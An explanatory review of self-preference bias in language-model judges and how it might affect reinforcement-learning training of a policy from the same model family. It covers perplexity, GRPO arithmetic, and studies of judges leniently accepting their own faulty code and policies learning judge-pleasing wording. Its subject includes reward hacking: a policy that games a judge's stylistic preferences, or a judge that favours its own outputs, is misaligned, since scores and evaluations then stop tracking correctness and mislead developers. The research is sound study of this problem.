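# Self-preference bias when a language model is trained against a judge from its own family

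## Language-model judges, model families and self-preference

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampling routine draws one. After training a model on existing text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model in training is called the *policy*. A grader that is itself a language model is called a *judge*, as is a language model that only evaluates finished systems, for instance to rank chatbots.

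Some language-model judges score their own outputs, and text that resembles those outputs, higher than other graders do, which researchers call self-preference bias. This moves a rival down a few places in a ranking, but it could do more damage in a training reward. The policy is trained to raise its score, so it might learn to sound like the judge instead of answering better. The risk looks greatest when the policy and judge come from the same developer's series of models and write alike from the start.

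### What a judge does

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the formats that are still standard. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Either format can include a reference solution. Pairwise comparison is hard to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Single-answer grading avoids this problem but can miss small differences between two answers.

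A judge may give its verdict alone or with a written rationale. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes one judge that only names its preferred response and another that writes its own answer to the question, analyses both candidates, and then decides. The order of verdict and rationale also matters in training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained small policies on medical and scientific questions and varied the judge's format. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, giving a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best on average when the judge wrote its critique after the verdict. The researchers suggest this may be because a weak judge's faulty critique can distort the verdict that follows it.

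The policy receives the judge's assessment as a number. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows the judge a maths problem and a proposed solution and asks whether the final answer is correct, yes or no. The reward is the judge's raw score for the token "Yes" minus its raw score for "No", rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In *SIGMA* (2026), where the policy is its own judge, each judging call includes some brief reasoning, but only the final verdict enters the reward. The policy therefore never reads the judge's prose in these set-ups. If it picks up the judge's wording, that is because the judge ranked some of the policy's own answers above others.

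Developers use language models as judges because many tasks have no answer key. A short program can check a sum, but no program can check a travel post about Hawaii, one of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues used. Human ratings are slow and expensive. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Training on such verdicts assumes that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown can stand in for correctness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) states this assumption and argues against it.

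### How a score changes the policy

Most of the recent training experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of answers, and the judge scores all of them. The algorithm then converts each score $r_i$ into an *advantage*, its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

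$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the judge gives answers A, B, C and D scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3. The mean is 6, and the squared distances from it (9, 1, 1 and 9) average 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. Now suppose answer C gets two extra points because it uses the judge's favourite phrasing.

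| Answer | Score | Advantage | Score with C's bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.34 | 9 | +1.15 |
| B | 7 | +0.45 | 7 | +0.23 |
| C | 5 | −0.45 | 7 | +0.23 |
| D | 3 | −1.34 | 3 | −1.61 |

With the bonus, training makes C more probable instead of less. The other three answers lose a little, though they haven't changed.

If the judge had added two points to all four answers, the mean would have risen by two and every advantage would have stayed the same. Under GRPO, overrating everything the policy writes by the same amount therefore has no effect on training. But when answers are equally good, a tiny preference for one of them can affect the advantages as much as a large one. If three equally good answers score 6 and a fourth scores 6.1 for its phrasing, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, exactly as if it had scored 9. Only a group with all scores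 equal gives no learning signal, and Zhang and colleagues found that such groups are usually rarer with 0–10 ratings than with true/false verdicts.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Zhou uses DPO in a closed loop where one model writes answers, judges them, and trains itself to favour those it accepted over those it rejected.

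Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy before training. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, Yue and Vance (2026) set it to 0.2 in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, and Wang leaves the penalty out, so policies in some experiments could drift much further from the reference model than in others.

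### Perplexity and kinship

The usual measure of how familiar a text is to a model is *perplexity*. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading everything before it,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular model, with lower values meaning more predictable text. If the model gives each token in a text a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. If each token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. The same text can have a perplexity of 2 for one judge and 4 for another. A text is *familiar* to a judge if it has a low perplexity under that judge's own probabilities.

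Those two values are close to measured ones. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of openly downloadable models computed probabilities for one another's answers. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from the other families, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

What counts as a family needs some care. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways in which a judge can be related to a model that generates training data, and the scheme carries over to judge and policy:

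- They are the same model. SSR-Zero, a translation system that the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, alternates one pretrained model between translating and judging.
- One inherits from the other. A developer has fine-tuned one model to obtain the other, or has trained one on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same series, such as different sizes or versions of GPT, with a common architecture and much the same pretraining data.

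A *same-family judge* is one that is the policy itself, shares a line of descent with it, or comes from the same developer's series. A *cross-family judge* comes from another developer's series. The boundaries are not always clear. A frozen copy of the policy becomes an ancestor once the policy is updated. Wang counts Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 as two families, but they are one family under the definition used here, and would be under that of Li and colleagues, which groups versions of GPT together. Training on another model's outputs can also link models from different developers. Since developers seldom disclose their training data, an outsider may not know that a supposedly unrelated judge shares an ancestor with the policy.

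### Self-preference as a difference

A judge that picks its own answers 62% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be good. The bias is the excess over what others give the same answers. If $W(k, j)$ is the share of comparisons that model $j$'s outputs win when $k$ is the judge, the *self-preference* of $j$ is

$$W(j,j) - \text{average of } W(k,j) \text{ over the other judges } k$$

*Family preference* is the same difference for the outputs of the judge's relatives. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for other families can mislead, because it mixes bias with differences in answer quality. On this measure, Awuni and colleagues' Qwen judge looked heavily biased, at +0.160, and their judge from Yi, another series of Chinese models, looked neutral, at −0.004. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families and Yi's the weakest. When different judges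 were compared on the same answers, Qwen's answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others, while Yi's received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. The difference was 0.076 in both cases.

Some studies measure self-preference against human judgments. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such effect, and they thought they had too little data to settle the question. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) defines the bias by how often the judge agrees with humans. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where people had preferred it, but chose the rival answer in only 42.5% of the cases where people had preferred that one, a bias of 0.52.

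Measuring self-preference against human ratings can give a different result from measuring it against other model judges. If all language models overrate long answers and GPT-4 writes long ones, GPT-4 will show self-preference when compared with people but little or none when compared with other judges. The comparison with other judges is more relevant to a developer choosing between a related and an unrelated judge. However, it doesn't show whether the other judges are right, and a model may conceivably detect merits in its own text that they miss.

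### Three claims behind the worry

For self-preference to spoil the training of a related policy, three things have to be true:

1. Judges reward familiar text beyond its quality.
2. Training finds that extra reward and amplifies it.
3. A shared family makes the effect worse.

Wataoka and colleagues suspect that self-preference is caused by low perplexity, or how familiar the text is to the judge. But clear and correct answers are often predictable too, so any test has to hold quality fixed. Even if a judge is shown to prefer familiar text, the policy may never acquire that preference. Under GRPO, the preference affects training only if the policy's answers to the same question differ in familiarity and the judge's scores follow that difference. For this reason, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, treat whether the judge has a preference and whether the policy acquires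 it as separate questions.

Rising scores during training are weak evidence of self-preference by themselves, because a policy can raise its score in ways other than wording, such as by producing wrong answers that the judge fails to catch. Wang and Zhou both measure this on grade-school maths problems by counting the wrong answers that a judge accepts. Neither count shows whether the policy's phrasing has moved toward the judge's, because a policy might produce more accepted errors without changing its style, or adopt the judge's style without being wrong more often.

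The claim about families may be the weakest of the three. A related judge favours wordings close to those the policy already produces, so the policy can reach them easily. But if nearly everything the policy writes is familiar to the judge, every answer in the group gets nearly the same bonus, and subtracting the mean removes it. An unrelated judge's scores could differ more across the same four answers. The arithmetic does not determine which effect is larger, so testing the claim requires training one policy against related and unrelated judges of similar ability.

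### Drift toward the judge and drift toward oneself

If a policy trained against a judge from its own family ends up producing text to which the judge assigns higher probability, the policy may have moved toward the judge's wording. It may instead have undergone *sharpening*, in which a policy concentrates its samples on the answers that were already most probable under it.

Sharpening can occur without a judge. Wang compared the answers a policy gives when tokens are drawn at random according to their probabilities with those it gives when the most probable token is always chosen (greedy decoding). After 50 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the accuracy of random draws had risen by 13 percentage points for a small Qwen2.5 policy and by 23 for a larger one, while greedy accuracy showed no detectable change. The random draws had moved toward the greedy answers. Policies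 trained on the answer key instead of a judge showed the same pattern at that stage.

A limiting case shows why kinship blurs the two. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result: with a KL penalty of weight β, the best attainable policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $r$ the reward. Let the reward be pure familiarity, the logarithm of the probability $p_J(y)$ that the judge assigns to the answer. The optimum is then proportional to

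$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p_J(y)^{1/\beta}$$

If the judge is the policy before training, $p_J$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the result is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. In this case, imitating the judge is the same as sharpening the policy's own distribution.

Suppose β is 1, there are only two possible wordings, and the policy starts at 60% for the first and 40% for the second. Training with a copy of itself as judge moves the policy to 69% and 31%. A related judge that favours the first wording by 55 to 45 moves it to 65% and 35%. Because both models favour the first wording, an observer who sees only the policy's texts could not tell whether the policy's own preference or the judge's caused the shift. An unrelated judge that favours the second wording by 70 to 30 moves the policy to 39% and 61%. Sharpening cannot explain this shift, because the policy initially favoured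 the first wording.

Real rewards depend on much besides familiarity, so an experimenter needs a comparison run. Kim and Choi train two copies of a policy from the same starting weights on the same prompts, using judges that differ only in a planted preference for one animal or another. Taking the difference between the two trained policies cancels whatever both runs share, including sharpening, and leaves the judge's contribution. The shared change varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the signal they were looking for.

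## Whether judges favour familiar text or better text

The claim that judges reward familiar text beyond its quality grew out of two papers that first circulated in 2024 and explained self-preference differently. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked it to *self-recognition*, a judge's ability to tell its own outputs from those of others. Wataoka and colleagues then argued that judges overrate any text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If they are right, a policy can raise its reward under any judge through small changes of wording. Under the self-recognition explanation, the policy gains only when its text passes for the judge's own, which a related policy's text may do from the start of training.

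### Two explanations from 2024

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries of the same article, one its own and the other by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. They measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two answer tokens, averaged over both orders of the summaries, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

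The study had no human ratings of quality, but it could compare the judges with one another. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, then GPT-3.5, judging the same pairs by the same standard, should prefer its own with a confidence of 0.3, and the two numbers should add up to 1. For every pair of models they added up to more than 1, so at least one judge in each pair was biased toward its own summaries.

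GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy among alternatives from the other two models and from people. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. To test whether recognition affects preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with it, even when training used one news collection and testing used the other.

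One possible explanation for this correlation is that fine-tuning improved the models' summaries, making them both easier to recognise and more deserving of preference. But evaluators gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the originals, slightly below an even split. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fit the same trend. In another test, without fine-tuning, they labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary was labelled as theirs. The labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

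The false labels are the most direct evidence for recognition because they change only the stated author, but the effect appeared in just one of the two collections. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning taught each model to pick its own summary from two options, and the quality question offered the same kind of choice. The models may have carried the habit over to that question, in which case the result would not show that recognition shapes a judge's ordinary verdicts. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove a causal link.

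Wataoka and colleagues objected that this work did not compare the judges with human evaluators. They used Chatbot Arena, a public set of 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. Each judge computed the perplexity of both answers, given the user's question. The researchers binned the pairs by the difference in perplexity and counted how often the judge and people chose the first answer in each bin. If more predictable answers, which have lower perplexity, are simply better, people should prefer them as strongly as the judge does.

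Of the six models Wataoka and colleagues tested in this way, four favoured the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did: two sizes of Vicuna, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b, all early open chatbots. Tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave the same result. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. At equal perplexity differences, those four judges chose the first answer about equally often in both groups. Since every judge assigned lower perplexity to its own answers on average, the researchers concluded that a preference for familiar text might fully explain self-preference.

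The model oasst-pythia-12b gave too much weight to low perplexity and assigned its own text lower perplexity than other text, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. Favouring familiar text was evidently not enough to produce self-preference in this model. The perplexity test excluded GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias of the eight judges, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities.

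One of the GPT-4 examples shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list, while GPT-4 first said it could not see the user's surroundings. Human voters and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 rewards agreement with its own conventions, such as stating a caveat first. A caveat that GPT-4 habitually writes is also predictable to it, and could help it recognise the answer as its own. Recognition may itself depend on perplexity, if a model identifies its own text by picking the more predictable of two answers. An experiment to separate the explanations has to vary authorship while holding familiarity fixed.

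### Twelve judges and checkable criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran such a test. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each of which an answer either meets or fails. The researchers used twelve models, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude series, both to write answers and to judge them. They drew on three sets of tasks:

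- IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.
- LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The judge has to say whether a program passes a given test, and running the test gives the true result. The researchers used 177 problems with 5,685 tests.
- HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them matters of opinion. A majority vote of five large models served as the reference.

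For each judge they took the answers that failed a criterion and counted how often the judge marked the criterion as met. This is the judge's false-positive rate. They divided the rate on the judge's own outputs by the average rate on the outputs of unrelated models:

$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{\text{false-positive rate of } J \text{ on its own outputs}}{\text{average false-positive rate of } J \text{ on unrelated models' outputs}}$$

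A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The measure is based on failures that the judge accepted, so it does not by itself show that wording influenced the verdict. The judges differed greatly on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Own failures accepted | Unrelated models' failures accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
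| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

The ratio is a poor guide to how safe a judge would be as a source of reward. Gemma 3 12B shows no self-preference but accepts about 60% of failures, whichever model produced them. GPT-5 has the highest ratio but accepts fewer of its own failures than Gemma does.

The difficulty of spotting GPT-5's rare mistakes explains some of its high ratio, but far from all of it. GPT-5 failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests. To test whether difficulty mattered, Pombal and colleagues split programs into four groups by how accurately the twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups and fell to zero in the easiest. They also looked at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to accept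 its own failure as Claude Sonnet's, and 12.3 times as likely to accept its own as the large Qwen model's.

The effect was smaller on the other tasks. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it given the statistical uncertainty. On HealthBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its usual leniency would explain. The two Llama judges had ratios of 0.80 and 0.71, so they judged their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

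To test whether familiarity explains self-preference, the researchers sorted all twelve models' outputs by their perplexity under each judge and divided them into quarters. If familiarity is the full explanation, the ratio should return to 1 among texts that are about equally familiar. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and computed separate ratios for the judge's own outputs that it did and did not identify as its own.

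| Tasks | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter | Ratio for own outputs the judge recognised | Ratio for own outputs it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench suggests that familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. The corresponding HealthBench ratio is barely above 1, and on IFEval no self-preference remained among the most familiar texts. The higher-perplexity quarters provide little evidence because judges' own outputs rarely fall in them and the estimates range from 0 to more than 17.

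Sorting the texts into quarters also doesn't fully remove differences in familiarity. Each judge's own outputs make up one twelfth of the texts, and the lowest quarter holds three times as many. The judge's own outputs could therefore still be the most familiar texts in that quarter, which could partly explain the remaining self-preference.

Recognition was much more strongly associated with leniency on LiveCodeBench. Judges were lenient toward their own programs when they claimed to have written them and unusually strict when they did not. On HealthBench, recognised outputs had a ratio of almost exactly 1, and on IFEval the two ratios were too close to distinguish statistically. Another possible explanation for the LiveCodeBench result is that judges are more inclined to claim programs that look correct to them. Their answers to "did you write this?" and "does this pass?" would then agree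 because both depend on the same mistaken assessment, and recognition would accompany the leniency without causing it.

The perplexity and recognition results cover only the nine *open-weight* judges, whose parameters anyone can download, and not GPT-5 or the two Claude models. As in the earlier study, outsiders could not compute perplexities for the judge with the largest bias. For the nine judges tested, familiarity does not fully explain the bias, at least in grading code. Wataoka and colleagues' finding that judges favour familiar answers in open conversation still stands, since preferring predictable prose may have little to do with accepting a faulty program.

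### When the judge's own answer is better

Even a fair judge will often pick its own answers if it is the strongest competitor. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, examined this possibility using tasks with checkable answers: maths problems (MATH500), factual multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents.

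The objection was largely right. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the tasks, and they preferred their own answers more often. Chen and colleagues then looked at comparisons where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and they call a model's preference for its own correct answer legitimate self-preference. On the maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time.

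Harmful self-preference can be measured as how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of such cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Larger and more capable models generally did worse on this measure.

The two results are compatible because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a judge answers 950 of 1,000 problems correctly, and its opponent is right only on the other 50. If the judge picks its own answer every time it is right and in 43 of the 50 cases where it is wrong, then 950 of its 993 votes for itself, or 95.7%, are correct. Yet it has also picked its own answer in 86% of the cases where it was wrong. That is a serious flaw in a training reward, which has to penalise the policy's mistakes.

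The 86% may not reflect favouritism. If a model works out that the answer to a problem is 12 when it is 15, it will probably prefer a solution that ends in 12, whichever model wrote it. The harmful measure counts this as self-preference, even though the judge has only repeated an error. Telling favouritism from repeated error requires a comparison with other models' wrong answers, which Pombal and colleagues' ratio includes.

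The effect of written reasoning fits the idea that many of these verdicts are repeated errors. When Chen and colleagues let the judges reason step by step before the verdict, harmful self-preference fell, and it fell further with models trained to produce long chains of reasoning. The relative improvement was larger on maths and code than on factual questions. Reworking a calculation can expose a mistake, but reasoning helps less when the model lacks a fact.

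More reasoning does not reliably remove favouritism. Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet used on IFEval. Accuracy improved slightly with more effort, but the self-preference ratios did not fall. Claude Sonnet's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and 1.63 at high effort, although both figures have wide uncertainty.

### How much of the preference is style

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the maths tests) used three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as independent "gold" judges. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons a model's answers win when the model itself is the judge, minus the share they win according to the gold judges. The gold labels matched human labels for 74% of the 100 answer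 pairs checked.

Subtracting the gold judges' win rate for a model from the win rate it gives itself can reverse the apparent direction of the bias. When the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The Llama model gave the Qwen answers 50.0%, which alone would suggest self-preference, but the gold judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself by the gold judges' standard.

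In the paper's model of the bias, δ is the quality gap between two answers and b is the judge's bonus for its own. The score is the average of

$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where σ turns a difference in merit into a probability of winning. Suppose b is 0.5. With equally good answers, the bonus raises the win rate from 50% to 62%. If the judge's answer is already better by 2 units, the same bonus raises it from 88% to 92%. One and the same bias can therefore produce a score of 12 points or 4, depending on the opponent, and scores from different pairs of models are not directly comparable.

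To measure how much style contributes to the bias, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, then repeated the judging without DeepSeek-V3 among the gold judges. With the attractive style, the bias of Llama models without instruction training fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. With the humorous style, the bias of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.0% to 1.2% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

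These falls do not depend on whether the gold judges are right. When two models judge the same pairs, raising the gold win rate of one lowers that of the other by the same amount, so the gold labels cancel when the two scores are added. The sum is the amount by which the models' combined win rates for themselves exceed 100%. Panickssery and colleagues used the same logic. This excess fell from 22.0 to 8.6 points for the two Llama models, or about 61%, and from 10.4 to 7.1 points for the Qwen pair, or about 32%.

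The evidence does not establish that style accounts for 61% of Llama's self-preference. A poor judge can appear to favour itself just by guessing. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 30% of the time but it chooses between answers at random, its own will win 50% of the time, giving it a bias score of 20 points without any favouritism. Llama-3.1-8B was a weak judge, prompted with just two examples, so guessing could account for some of its 18.7% score. DeepSeek-V3 may also have repaired some of Llama's clumsier answers, which would narrow the quality gap and lower the score even if style played no role.

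The rewriting could also make style look less important than it is, because the new versions may keep traces of each model's wording or organisation. The researchers checked that the rewriting preserved meaning by plotting numerical representations of the original and rewritten answers. These largely overlapped, but such a plot could easily fail to show a changed fact or a corrected error. The bias that remains after rewriting could therefore come from leftover style, from content, or from poor judgement.

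In a second experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues changed the models instead of the texts, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations. The bias scores fell from 10.5% to 2.1% for Llama and from 2.1% to 1.1% for Qwen. The shared training may have made the two models write more alike, so that each judge found it harder to tell its own answers from the other model's. It may also have taught the models to judge by similar standards, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

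### Equal-quality pairs

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality by comparing only answers that looked equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers, from 20 models on 100 questions, for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline built from comparisons without the judge's own answers to remove the effects of order and general stylistic taste.

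When the two answers in a pair are equally good, a judge that chooses at random picks its own half the time, so guessing no longer looks like favouritism. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad would then also look fair. Yang and colleagues therefore included only judges that chose the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large quality difference (2.5 points or more).

Chen, Wang and colleagues found much lower bias scores in larger models, with Qwen2.5 falling from 41.7% at half a billion parameters to 2.1% at 14 billion. Yang and colleagues later found that strong models often had as much self-preference as weaker ones, or more. The smallest Qwen models' high scores may be largely due to poor judging, since each was compared with the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B. If so, removing incompetent judges and unequal pairs would also remove larger models' apparent advantage.

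The pairs of equal-quality answers are only as reliable as the scores used to choose them. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Averaging their scores reduces this noise. When three experts grouped difficult borderline answers by quality, their grouping agreed with the automatic one on 79.8% of pairs. But if both scoring models favour the same feature of style, the method counts that feature as quality.

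### Changing how the judge works

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy that requires changing only the prompt. The new prompt has the judge compare the answers on one dimension at a time instead of asking which is better overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The researchers borrowed the idea from psychology, where breaking a hard decision into smaller ones makes people rely less on first impressions. Narrower questions may limit how much a pleasing style affects the judge's verdict.

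Asking judges narrower questions does not always reduce self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on IFEval, judges were slightly more lenient toward their own answers when they graded one criterion at a time than when they saw all the criteria at once. They showed much stronger self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they graded each separately, perhaps because their own answer is easier to pick out next to another. A developer who uses separate grades as the reward already avoids the more biased format.

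The criteria themselves can also affect self-preference. On HealthBench, criteria that deduct points for faults attracted somewhat more self-preference than criteria that describe merits. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were especially prone to it, although the estimate for communication is very uncertain. Longer criteria did not attract more self-preference. On IFEval, dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most reduced the bias. In training, dropping such criteria might also reduce the reward for qualities that are hard to judge but worth having.

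Pombal and colleagues also replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five models from different series. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, none of the individual changes was statistically clear. Voting cannot remove errors that the judges share, and these five often accepted the same failures. In an analysis of many committees, the members' accuracy mattered more than the number of model families they came from.

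Wataoka and colleagues suggest a variant of voting that gives a judge's vote less weight on texts the judge finds especially predictable. This targets familiarity directly, but it requires access to the probabilities the judges assign to the text. It could also reduce a judge's influence on answers that are predictable because they are correct.

Paraphrasing could be the most direct way to avoid rewarding the judge's favourite phrases. A third model would rewrite each of the policy's answers before the judge scored it, so the policy could gain little from wording that the rewriting removes. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested rewriting only for evaluating finished answers. Using it in training would require another round of text generation for each sampled answer. It would also remove the policy's incentive to write well, since the rewriting would fix clumsy prose before the judge saw it. And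 the judge could still accept a wrong answer, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve the error.

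## How far the preference extends to a judge's relatives

A judge that supplies a training reward usually grades text from a relative, such as a smaller model in the same series or a policy that started as a copy of the judge and has since changed. It rarely grades its own text, so for most training runs self-preference matters only if it extends to relatives.

### Students of the judge

In *Preference Leakage* (ICLR 2026), Li and colleagues studied models that had learned from a judge's text. They had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, with each copy learning to reproduce the answers of one of the three, a method called *supervised fine-tuning*. Each copy is a *student* of the model whose answers it learned. They took the smaller models straight after pretraining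 so that the students would not already have another chatbot's style.

Students of two different teachers then answered questions from two public test sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and both teachers compared the answers in pairs. If a teacher favours text like its own, its student should win more often when that teacher is the judge. Let $W(k,i)$ be the share of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when $k$ is the judge, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(j,i)$. The *preference leakage score* for teachers $i$ and $j$ is

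$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 40% when Gemini judges. GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above the average of 50%. The same holds for Gemini and its student, so the score is 20%. For evenly matched students like these, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points. For unequal students, it overstates the gap. If the stronger student wins 85% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 75% when the other teacher does, the judges differ by 10 points but the score is 15.6%.

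| Teachers, also acting as judges | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it cannot show which of them is biased. Both pairs of teachers with large scores include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama gave each other's students almost the same win rates, although each had a student of its own to favour. One judge with unusual preferences could have produced the same table, although Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread.

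The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text. For this they used only two Mistral models, one trained on GPT-4o's text and the other on Gemini's, a pair with a large score.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer is the judge's student, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer is the judge's student, new prompts | 22.3% |
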